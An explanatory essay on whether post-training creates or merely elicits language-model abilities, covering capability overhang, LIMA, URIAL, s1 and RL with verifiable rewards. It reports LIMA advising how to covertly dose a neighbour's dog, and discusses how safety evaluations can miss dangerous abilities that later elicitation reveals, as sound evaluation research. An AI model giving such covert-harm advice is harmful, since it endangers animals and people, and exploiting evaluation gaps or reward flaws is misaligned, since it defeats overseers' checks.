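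Many comparisons between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning are therefore unfair. If reinforcement learning beats fine-tuning on ordinary human demonstrations, the reason may be that it had a way to find the model's rare successes. A fairer comparison would be with supervised fine-tuning on responses selected using the same reward. OpenAI's FeedME, which fine-tuned models on top-rated responses, was close to this.

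Li and Liu expect some readers to object that reinforcement learning can create capabilities, for instance when a program can check a solution that no human has demonstrated. They agree, but credit the whole system, including any search or interaction that found the solution. This is reasonable, although it makes their position harder to refute. Reinforcement learning always involves generating responses and selecting among them, and they don't say exactly how much exploration is needed before reweighting counts as discovery.

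### Objections to accessible support

The most serious difficulty is that accessible support depends on how many samples a researcher can draw. A response with a probability of 0.1% has a 10% chance of appearing in 100 samples and a 99% chance in 5,000. If post-training makes that response reliable, a researcher who can draw only 100 samples will probably call this creation, while one who can draw 5,000 will call it elicitation, even though the model and the training are the same. As sampling gets cheaper, researchers will find that abilities they thought post-training had created were already latent in the base model.

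Li and Liu accept that the boundary depends on the base model, the sampling method, how success is judged and the available compute. They present accessible support as a diagnostic concept with no single correct way to estimate it, and ask researchers to state the mechanism behind a gain. That seems right, because "the base model already had this ability" is too vague for someone else to check unless it is restated as something like "the base model produces this in 100 samples." But their paper reports no experiments of its own, so it doesn't show how often real post-training falls on each side of the boundary.

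The boundaries between the regimes are also less clear than the list suggests. A task that requires five steps, each with a 30% chance of success, looks like a barrier to someone who draws 128 samples and like an ordinary rare success to someone who draws several thousand. Taken literally, the unsupported regime is nearly empty, because Li and Liu say that language models seldom assign a probability of exactly zero.

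Their treatment of supervised fine-tuning has a different problem. To fit it into the formula, they work out what reward would have turned the base model's probabilities into those of the demonstrations. Such a reward exists for any demonstrations to which the base model gives nonzero probability, including ones that teach the model a great deal. So being able to describe fine-tuning as reweighting is not evidence that it only elicits existing capabilities.

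Reweighting also describes one prompt at a time, but post-training is mostly meant to change what a model does with prompts it has never seen. Wang and colleagues never rewarded multi-step answers, but those answers still improved. InstructGPT followed instructions in French after training on almost entirely English data. We can't use the formula to predict how training on some prompts will affect others, because that depends on how the network represents them.

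OpenAI's statement about GPT-3 therefore needs evidence from GPT-3 itself. A few-shot prompt closed about two-fifths of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT in labellers' preferences, so the original model was already capable of at least that part of the improvement. A better prompt might have produced the rest, or InstructGPT may have learned it from the demonstrations and rankings. We can't tell which from the 2% figure.

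## Capability overhang: abilities of a released model that go unused or unnoticed

A released model can have an ability for months or years before anyone finds or uses it. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, calls this a capability overhang, and many people have used the term to explain ChatGPT. The term covers at least three different gaps, and ChatGPT is better evidence for some than for others.

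### From spare hardware to unnoticed abilities

"Overhang" first referred to computer hardware. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines a hardware overhang as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. There would then soon be many copies of the first such system. If the software came first, the first system would be expensive and would stay rare for a while.

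The related term "computing overhang" covers better use of the same machines. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* gives the example of a production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000.

In July 2020, two months after the GPT-3 paper, a forum post titled *Are we in an AI overhang?* defined an overhang as a situation in which people had been able to build transformative AI for some time without realising it. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million in computing, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment. The post warned that GPT-3 could set off projects a hundred times larger within months, though those larger models would still have to be trained.

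Clark used the term "overhang" for models that already existed. In *Import AI 310* (2022), an issue of his newsletter dated two days before ChatGPT's release, he discussed a list of 137 "emergent" abilities compiled by Jason Wei, the FLAN paper's first author. Small models do very badly at these tasks and larger ones suddenly do much better. Examples include unscrambling words and explaining Swahili proverbs. Researchers knew about these abilities only because somebody had built a test for each one, so Clark inferred that there were others nobody had thought to test for. He had probably used the term before, since he begins the item by remarking that the overhang keeps getting more significant.

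The reasoning goes back at least to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), which Clark wrote with colleagues at Anthropic. They pointed out that developers can predict how well a larger model will predict text overall, but not which specific abilities it will have. A company can therefore train a model successfully and still not know what the model can do.

In *Import AI 321* (2023), published a week after GPT-4's release, Clark wrote that GPT-4, "like GPT-3 before it, has a capability overhang", and that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what the model could do. He expected users to discover its most impressive applications together over the following months and years.

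For GPT-4 this was a forecast, and it was hard to check because unnoticed abilities can't be counted. The claim about GPT-3 was made with hindsight, since by 2023 researchers had spent nearly three years finding prompts that got more out of models of that generation, such as asking them to work through a problem step by step.

### Three gaps

The phrase can refer to any of these:

- The elicitation gap is the difference between how a model performs by default and how it performs with the best prompting, tools or light training that anyone has found.
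- The perception gap is the difference between what a model can do and what people believe it can do.
- The adoption gap is the difference between what a model can do and what people actually use it for.

A model can have one of these gaps without the others. The GPT-3 paper reported scores with and without worked examples in the prompt, so its readers knew roughly how large GPT-3's elicitation gap was on those tests. Someone may know that a chatbot can write spreadsheet formulas but never ask for one, perhaps because their job involves no spreadsheets.

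People may also overestimate a model's reliability after seeing one fluent answer. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) states that brief interactions with these models are often misleading, and that applies to good first impressions as much as to bad ones.

Stronger models that a company has built but not released are a separate matter. OpenAI already had GPT-4 when it launched ChatGPT, but no prompt could have got GPT-4's abilities out of GPT-3.5. OpenAI made those abilities available by releasing GPT-4. When a model is already public, people can find and use its overlooked abilities without the developer's help or knowledge.

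### The ChatGPT argument, premise by premise

The argument that ChatGPT revealed an overhang goes roughly like this:

1. Developers could already use the model behind ChatGPT, or one very like it.
2. ChatGPT's benchmark scores were hardly better than that model's.
3. The public response was enormous.
4. So the ability had been there all along, and people had not seen it.

The first premise is evidence of an adoption gap. Developers had been able to use text-davinci-002 for months, but very few members of the public had tried it. The premise is weaker if "the model" means text-davinci-003, which had just come out, and false if it means the GPT-3 of 2020.

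The second premise is the best evidence for an elicitation gap. The scores that hardly moved mostly came from tests where researchers had picked good prompts or supplied worked examples, so those scores were close to the best each model could do. Scale AI's test gave no such help, and text-davinci-003 did much better on it than text-davinci-002. If training raises a model's default performance to the level of its best performance without raising the best, it has probably brought out an ability the model already had.

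That reasoning applies only to what the benchmarks measured, though, which was how well models classify reviews and compare sentences. Few people signed up for ChatGPT to do either. If people liked it for its conversation, flat scores on sentence comparison can't show that the older model was equally good to talk to.

The third premise is about public perception, and several observers' accounts support it. In *ChatGPT is Social Medias Newest Star*, a New York Times newsletter from December 2022, Lopez quoted the technology columnist Kevin Roose, who described ChatGPT as the moment when a technology people had heard about "finally became real to them". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had been working since that summer on ways to detect AI-written text, recalled in *Should GPT exist?* that the rest of the world suddenly noticed the problem in December. Paul Christiano offered a similar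 explanation, that ChatGPT had arrived when the public's idea of language models was well behind the reality.

Most of these newly impressed people had never used GPT-3. They were surprised by all the progress since the last chatbot they had tried, including progress in pretraining, so we can't use their surprise to measure how much anyone had overlooked in one particular model. The reactions of people who had used the earlier models are better evidence.

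People in an online discussion debated whether ChatGPT was progress over GPT-3 or just a tool for discovering what good prompt writers could already do with GPT-3. Before ChatGPT came out, one participant had tried to get GPT-3 to produce dialogue, and the replies were often incoherent. ChatGPT convinced them that they had underestimated GPT-3 and had never been very good at finding prompts. They said it had changed their mind more than almost anything else they had seen from a language model.

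Another participant drew the opposite conclusion. They had asked text-davinci-002 about two people who throw rocks at a window at the same time, and whether the window would still have broken if one of them hadn't thrown. The model gave nonsense answers half the time, while ChatGPT handled such questions well, so they thought its capabilities had improved. Somebody later put a slightly reworded version to text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, and all three got it right. (Adding "Let us think" to the prompt made text-davinci-002 get it wrong.)

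A couple of attempts per model is too few to count as a proper experiment, but the results show how easily a user can conclude that a model can't do a task when it does it only some of the time.

The conclusion follows from the three premises only if the earlier models could already do what the public valued in ChatGPT, which is partly true. John Schulman thought text-davinci-003 came fairly close to ChatGPT but was worse at knowing its own limits. The argument is convincing as a claim that people had underestimated language models in general, but much less convincing as a claim that everything they liked about ChatGPT was already present and unnoticed in GPT-3.

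### What a test at release can miss

An elicitation gap matters for safety because developers' pre-release tests for dangerous abilities can miss some of them. If a model fails to help with a cyberattack in such a test, that shows only that it failed with the prompts and tools the testers tried. Someone may find a better method a year later, and by then the model may be in wide use. Clark wrote about GPT-4 in March 2023 that the full range of a model's possible misuses is unknown if nobody knows what it can do.

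Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to estimate how much such methods add. They reviewed what they called post-training enhancements, a broad category that includes prompts, tools such as web browsers, programs that run a model as an agent, ways of choosing among many answers, and fine-tuning on better data. To compare them, they converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute $C$ does as well with the enhancement as an unenhanced model trained with compute $C'$, then:

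$$\text{CEG}=\frac{C'}{C}$$

One example is a mathematics experiment in which a second model, the verifier, picks the best of many proposed solutions. Training the verifier on human judgements of each step, rather than only on whether the final answer was right, raised the score by about 8 percentage points. In the same experiment, a model pretrained with about 200 times more compute scored 20 points higher. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by $200^{8/20}$, or about 8.

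Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning for them typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training, and prompting needed no training. In one case, researchers turned GPT-3.5 into an agent that tested and revised its own code. On a set of programming problems, the agent beat GPT-4 given a basic prompt, even though GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much compute to train. The agent also used about 80 times as much compute per problem as generating a single answer, which would be expensive for a business but not much of an obstacle to someone who needs to succeed only once.

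InstructGPT had one of the largest gains in the review, a factor of more than 3,900 for following instructions. Davidson and colleagues got this by multiplying a factor of 30 for supervised fine-tuning by a factor of 130 for RLHF. In a footnote to the same passage, however, they multiplied 4 by 130 and got 520. They warned that the measure was too optimistic because it counts labellers' preferences, which RLHF trains a model to satisfy. They found no gain on many standard language tests.

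Davidson and colleagues also credited InstructGPT with a gain of over 130 on three other benchmarks, where the 1.3-billion-parameter version beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But on one of these, TruthfulQA, human judges had rated the small InstructGPT slightly below the GPT-3 of its own size, so the training can't have caused a large improvement there. They describe this kind of problem in their paper. If larger models do no better on a test, even a tiny improvement looks equivalent to an enormous amount of compute.

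Their other estimates have similar weaknesses. They ran no experiments, and researchers who publish a new technique tend to choose tests that make it look good. On one mathematics benchmark, their logarithmic formula gave a gain of 1.2 million for fine-tuning combined with taking the most common of many answers. They said some of these results seemed implausibly high. The review is better evidence that cheap methods often add a lot than it is for any single estimate.

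Only part of the gain comes from latent ability. A step-by-step prompt gives the model no new information, so almost all of any improvement comes from eliciting ability it already had. But a web browser supplies facts the model may never have learned, and a small model fine-tuned on GPT-4's explanations is learning from a stronger one. This distinction matters less for a safety test than for the claim that these methods elicit latent ability, because an attacker can use an answer whether the model knew it or looked it up.

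Davidson and colleagues recommended that evaluators use the best enhancements available when testing for dangerous abilities and treat the results as a lower bound. They also suggested a safety buffer, with developers introducing protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. Their example was Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time and reached a threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

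Ten percent is less strict than it may sound, because a user who can try ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. The buffer also allows for later training, which can turn an occasional success into a reliable one. It is harder to say how large the buffer should be, because that depends on how much future methods will add, which evaluators don't know when they run the test.

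Cheap enhancements also make AI harder to regulate. Governments could track very large training runs, because few organisations can afford the chips. Davidson and colleagues pointed out that this would miss someone who improves an existing model for a ten-thousandth of the original cost.

Their review covers models from 2020 to 2023, and developers now do much more of the elicitation themselves. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code rewards a model for every successful method it finds, so outsiders probably have less left to discover on such tasks. They may have more to discover on messy work where no program can check the result. A cautious evaluator could assume that, with better elicitation, a model would do as well on that work as it already does on the tasks it was trained on.

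### The term in 2026

OpenAI now uses "capability overhang" mainly for the adoption gap. In January 2026, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* defined it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. In *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the company's programme for governments, instead described an overhang between people who are taking advantage of the tools "and everybody else". Under his definition, underuse shared equally by everyone would not count as an overhang.

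The idea spread quickly among executives that winter. Fortune (2026) reported that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had heard it repeatedly at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* said that both OpenAI and Microsoft argued that models were more capable than the people using them. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, said at a conference in February that workers gave AI tasks that were too small or far too big, according to Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026).

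OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) tries to measure the gap by counting reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working out an answer. Among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user, and nearly three times as many per message. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times as many as the typical subscriber. Even among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% had never used a reasoning model and 12% had never used search.

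The Enterprise figures are fairly good evidence of an adoption gap, since Enterprise users had the tools and their employers were paying for them. The token counts are harder to interpret. OpenAI acknowledged that they were an imperfect proxy because they don't measure how much the tools could do at their best. They don't measure benefit either. Someone who wants a recipe for lentil soup needs very little reasoning from the model and wouldn't get a better recipe by using seven times as much.

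OpenAI also benefits when people use more of its product. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* called OpenAI's warning about this gap partly advertising, and added that AI may not be ready for use everywhere. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), thought talk of a capability gap was a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI lacked "clear product-market fit", meaning a product that clearly meets a demand.

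OpenAI's history gives Evans's objection some force. Millions of people started using its product after the company changed it, though between 2020 and 2022 one could have said that the public was failing to take advantage of GPT-3 and needed lessons in writing prompts. Even when a gap between ability and use is real, closing it can be mostly the developer's responsibility.

The gap was still there in late 2026. In October, *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity and savings goals* (Moore, 2026) reported the research firm's figure. Some of those goals may have been unrealistic, so the figure doesn't measure how much the models could have achieved. In November, *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) found that businesses were spending billions of dollars on access to AI tools, but most hadn't worked out what to do next.

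Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, reports in *The Organizational AI Gap* (30 November 2026) that executives at companies that had adopted AI aggressively kept describing the same pattern to him. In almost every company, a few teams of two or three people had become ten to a hundred times more productive than a year earlier, while the company as a whole had not. These are executives' impressions, not measurements, but comparing teams inside one company is more informative than comparing countries or subscribers, because colleagues probably have access to much the same models. Mollick puts much of the blame on the design of the tools, which let one person direct one AI or many agents but do little to help people work together.

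## How little post-training is enough to make a usable assistant

If a base model already has most of an assistant's abilities, very little post-training should make it usable. In 2023 researchers began testing this by cutting post-training down to a thousand examples, and then by replacing it with a prompt of a few hundred words. Raters often liked the resulting answers, but the models looked weaker on tests of factual accuracy and mathematics.

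### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (here, post-training) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If this is right, post-training mostly gets the model to answer in the style of a helpful assistant instead of continuing the text in some other way.

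"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts paired with responses, about 750,000 tokens, without preference data or reinforcement learning. The researchers took 750 examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and sampled 50 from an academic collection. They chose prompts on many subjects and responses in a consistent style.

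Raters compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other chatbots on 300 new prompts. They judged its response at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as text-davinci-003's 65% of the time. GPT-4 and text-davinci-003 had different base models from LIMA's, so LIMA's success against text-davinci-003 may be due as much to LLaMA as to the thousand examples. The fairest comparison was with a copy of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 automatically generated examples, and raters tended to prefer LIMA to that too.

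The dialogue results are better evidence for the hypothesis. None of the 1,000 training examples was a multi-turn conversation, yet the researchers rated 45.2% of LIMA's replies in ten test conversations as excellent. After they added 30 conversations to the training data, 76.1% were excellent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty conversations seem far too few to teach a model how to keep track of a discussion, so the base model probably had most of that ability already.

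Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on increasingly large samples of Stack Exchange answers, but ChatGPT rated the model's responses no more helpful even when the sample was 16 times as large. Filtering the answers for quality and style raised the rating by half a point on a six-point scale.

LIMA was usable but not very safe. Only 13 of its training examples paired a harmful request with a partial or full refusal, and it responded safely to 6 of 10 malicious test prompts. When a user planned to quiet a neighbour's dog by slipping something into its food, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product, and that writing such careful training examples takes a lot of effort.

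The paper presents its results as strong support for the hypothesis. The experiment confirms one of its predictions, that a few good examples can produce responses people like. But most requests for recipes, stories and advice don't require difficult reasoning, so the ratings are poor evidence about whether a model learns to reason in pretraining.

### Which words change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined the effect of post-training token by token. They had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, respond to 1,000 instructions. At every position in a response, they gave the base model the preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token. That token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%.

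Where the models differed, the chat model's tokens were mostly words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" or "Remember". In an answer about a dog breed, the word "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length all matched the base model's first choices. Given only the opening words "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could write the rest of the answer. The models differed most at the start of a response and less as it went on.

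These percentages make post-training look less important than it is, because the base model is given everything the chat model has already written. The chat model's responses averaged 247 words, so even at one token per word, the remaining 7.8% is about 19 positions where the base model would probably have written something else. Any of these could change the rest of the response. If the new token is "sorry", the rest may be a refusal, and in a calculation one different digit can make the answer wrong. The study is good evidence that the facts in a response come from pretraining, but weaker evidence that the two models are about equally useful.

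Lin and colleagues then tried to replace the training with a prompt. Their method, URIAL, puts 1,011 tokens of text before the user's request. This text describes a helpful and honest assistant and gives three worked examples. The example answers restate the question, use a numbered list where suitable, and end with a friendly summary. In one example, a user asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant comforts the user and suggests better ways to deal with the theft.

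OpenAI's models rated the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model averaged 3.33 with a simple template and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the 4.67 for Meta's RLHF version. The 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 4.33 with URIAL, and its RLHF version averaged 4.47. URIAL leaves the weights unchanged, so these results are stronger evidence than LIMA's that the base models could already behave like assistants.

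Some of the gain may come from judges liking the style. The smaller Llama 2 model that Lin and colleagues tested scored 3.56 for factuality when prompted with examples that had plain answers, and 4.16 with URIAL. Three examples can't have supplied the facts for hundreds of unrelated questions. Perhaps writing longer, more organised answers helped the model retrieve facts it had already learned, or perhaps GPT-4 rated answers higher for sounding authoritative. People comparing pairs of responses agreed with the automatic ratings 87.8% of the time, but they may share this bias.

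Models using URIAL were well behind OpenAI's on mathematics and coding, as were the other open models in the study. Lin and colleagues say such tasks may still require training.

### Knowledge and confidence

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares a much stronger model before and after RLHF. On the multiple-choice sections of academic and professional exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. Some exam scores changed much more. AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, while AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%. Many of the exams have only 30 to 60 questions, so much of this variation could be chance.

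OpenAI's prompts for these questions included worked examples with explanations, which made the task clear to the base model. OpenAI did not run the same comparison on essays and other written answers, because its prompts for those probably favoured a model that follows instructions. The near-identical averages are therefore good evidence that RLHF added almost no exam knowledge, but not that an ordinary user would find the base model equally good at explaining chemistry.

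Post-training made GPT-4's calibration significantly worse on a subset of MMLU questions, on which the base model was highly calibrated. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that the base version of Llama 2 was also well calibrated, and that the chat version's answers depended more on how the question was worded. These changes are hard to describe as matters of style, so the hypothesis is incomplete even for questions where post-training doesn't change the score.

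RLHF also greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, on which the base model had done only slightly better than GPT-3.5. One explanation that fits the hypothesis is that the base model had often learned the correct answer but repeated popular errors because they are common in its training text. However, OpenAI had not checked whether its post-training data included the test's questions.

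Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that a model can do well with raters after learning little more than style. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of other people's exchanges with ChatGPT. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

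The imitation model matched ChatGPT's style very closely. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, the imitation model 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. But when asked how one family of reinforcement learning algorithms improves on another, the imitation model produced a confident introduction, a neat list of differences and a summary, all with completely wrong content.

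The imitations did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse, on benchmarks of general knowledge, factual questions and coding. The scores below are for Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short answers.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

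ChatGPT scored 31. The last row used only about 6,000 examples, so a small amount of targeted training closed most of the gap between the larger model and ChatGPT. Some of that gain is probably practice in giving an answer of a few words, because the benchmark requires an exact match. The exact-match requirement may also explain part of the fall in the middle row, since a correct but chatty answer can fail to match. The flat results may also depend on the training recipe, since Wang, Ivison and colleagues used similar conversations to raise a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's MMLU score by seven points.

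Gudibande and colleagues, whose imitation study came out in the same month as *LIMA*, agree that pretraining is the main source of a model's capabilities, even though their study looks like a rebuttal. They describe fine-tuning as a light way to get a model to use knowledge it already has, and they recommend better base models over more imitation data. Their evidence suggests that raters' preferences are an unreliable way to judge whether a small model has caught up with a large one. LIMA's 43% against GPT-4 may have the same problem, because its answers could have looked better to raters than they were.

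### Reasoning and the amount of data

Mathematics is where more data most clearly helps. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that improvements in a task's style and format level off after about 100 examples, much as the hypothesis predicts, but that accuracy on mathematics and on questions requiring several steps keeps rising. With $D$ training examples, performance $P$ follows a power law:

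$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If $b$ were 10, for instance, doubling the data would raise a score of 40% to about 43%. The gains get more expensive, but they don't stop at a thousand examples. (They must stop somewhere, because no score can exceed 100%.)

The 2024 study's rising scores don't contradict LIMA's plateau, because LIMA had ChatGPT rate how helpful responses were, while the 2024 study checked whether answers were correct. More examples of an assistant's style add little once the model has learned it, but more practice at reasoning can still reduce mistakes. The rising scores also don't prove that the model gained a new ability, since practice may only have made an existing one more reliable.

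*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless got a large improvement in reasoning from 1,000 examples, each a difficult question with a long worked solution from one of Google's Gemini models. It trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for 26 minutes on 16 chips. The table compares the resulting model with others on AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American mathematics competition), MATH500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 advanced science questions).

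| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | no added examples | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Same method, all the data collected | 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek's distilled 32B model | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

Muennighoff and colleagues also made s1 run longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. This raised its AIME score to 56.7% without further training.

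*s1: Simple test-time scaling* suggests that the model had already seen large amounts of reasoning in pretraining and that fine-tuning "just activates" the ability. Yang (2026), one of the s1 project's two leaders, also interprets the result this way in a doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI*, arguing that reasoning was latent in the pretrained weights. The quality of the training data supports this reading. Only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions were correct by the team's own grading, so the model was probably learning how to work through problems more than it was learning mathematics.

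The experiment is far from proof. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already been through post-training, so the result doesn't show how much of its ability came from pretraining and how much from later training. The worked solutions came from a stronger reasoning model and may have taught it methods it would not have found alone. A thousand examples were also not enough to match DeepSeek's model, which solved about 22 of the 30 AIME problems, while s1 solved 15.

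Preparing the 1,000 training examples also took more work than their number suggests. The researchers collected 59,000 questions, had Gemini solve them all, and used other models to filter out the easy ones and sort the rest by subject. A model trained on a random thousand from the same pool scored only 36.7% on AIME.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, instead of counting examples. It restates the hypothesis as the claim that access to a pretrained model makes that program much shorter. A prompt can be part of such a program, and URIAL's 671-word prompt takes up about 4 kilobytes.

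The researchers found that programs of a few kilobytes could get strong performance from pretrained models in mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following. But when they compared versions of a model saved at different points in training, strong performance after pretraining often required programs of megabytes or gigabytes, while after post-training it took less than a kilobyte. The few-kilobyte results favour the hypothesis that the ability comes from pretraining, but where a base model needs a gigabyte program, the program may be supplying part of the ability.

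### Transferring an ability without training

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who proposed the Master Key Hypothesis, improved base models' reasoning without training them. Their method, UNLOCK, starts with two versions of a source model, one that shows a behaviour reliably and one that doesn't. The researchers run both on a small set of prompts and average the difference in their internal activity. They then convert this difference to fit another model and add it at each layer as that model generates text.

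One experiment took the difference between Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 before and after post-training and added it to the 14-billion-parameter base model. This raised the larger model's score on AGIEval Math from 61.1% to 71.3%, higher than the 67.8% it scored with its own post-training. Another experiment transferred step-by-step reasoning between two older Qwen models and raised the 7-billion-parameter target's score on MATH from 8.0% to 20.1%.

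This is stronger evidence of latent reasoning than s1 provides. The adjustment contains no solutions to particular problems, and in the first experiment it came from a smaller model, so most of the extra correct answers must have depended on what the larger base model had already learned. The method still required post-training the small model and choosing the adjustment's strength and other settings by testing them on separate problems. UNLOCK also helped more when the target model had gained more of the ability in pretraining.

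The meaning of "pretraining" has changed, though. Developers now often add reasoning problems and question-answering data in a stage between pretraining and post-training, and Balasubramanian and colleagues count this stage as pretraining. OpenAI had already mixed training problems from two mathematics benchmarks into GPT-4's pretraining data. A recent base model may therefore reason well partly because its developers had already trained it on the kind of data that others use in post-training.

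### How much post-training adds to different tasks

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared tasks using scores from about 7,000 models. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed, and treated that score as the practical limit.

Base models were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but well below it on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark and on IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys instructions such as a minimum word count. For a model pretrained with $10^{24}$ operations, about three times as many as GPT-3, the estimated limits were 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on the hardest MATH problems and 83% on IFEval. The limit for mathematics kept rising among newer models with the same pretraining compute, while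 the limits on four of the six tests were fairly stable.

Comparing base models with the best 2% of post-trained ones exaggerates what post-training usually adds. But the exaggeration affects every test, so it doesn't explain why the gap is small for knowledge and large for mathematics. The gap also doesn't show whether post-training taught an ability or brought out one the base model already had. A better prompt might close some of the gap. URIAL's high ratings suggest that it could for instruction following, though a judge who likes an answer may overlook a missed word count that IFEval's program would catch.

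A prompt or a thousand good examples can be enough to make an assistant that gives advice or writes a story. The table shows why that isn't enough for someone who needs correct mathematics.

| Type of task | Evidence | How much post-training adds |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | OpenAI measured 73.7% on GPT-4's multiple-choice exams before RLHF and 74.0% after | Almost nothing, and calibration gets worse |
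| Format and style | Lin and colleagues measured 3.33 out of 5 for the Llama 2 70B base model and 4.67 for its chat version | A lot, but a 1,011-token prompt did slightly better |
| Instruction following | Zhang and colleagues found base models well below the post-trained limit on IFEval | A lot, though prompting may replace some of it |
| Reasoning | Muennighoff and colleagues raised an AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0% with 1,000 examples, while DeepSeek's model reached 72.6% with 800,000 | A lot, with further gains from much more data |

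## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

Since 2024, developers have improved models' reasoning largely through reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers to math or coding problems. The method needs no raters or reward model, so the scoring has fewer flaws for the model to exploit, and training can run much longer than RLHF usually does. The gains have been large enough to make the elicitation claim much harder to believe for these models than it was for InstructGPT or ChatGPT.

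### o1 and R1-Zero

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained with RL to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. On AIME 2024, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time. The gap was much smaller on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, where o1 scored 90.8% and GPT-4o 88.0%. OpenAI also found that o1's accuracy kept rising as the company used more compute for RL. *T1* (2025) notes that earlier studies had suggested RL brought only modest gains in complex reasoning. After o1, post-training looked more like something developers could scale up, as they had scaled up pretraining, than like a finishing step.

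OpenAI's announcement doesn't identify o1's base model, so the differences between o1 and GPT-4o may not be due to RL alone. DeepSeek published a cleaner before-and-after comparison in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained R1-Zero by applying RL to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, without supervised fine-tuning.

For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. A program gave each one a reward for a correct final answer, plus a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compared each reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

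$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes a response more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Leaving the format reward aside, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct, $A_i$ is about 1.73 for each correct answer and about −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so $A_i$ is zero for every answer and the model learns nothing from that question.

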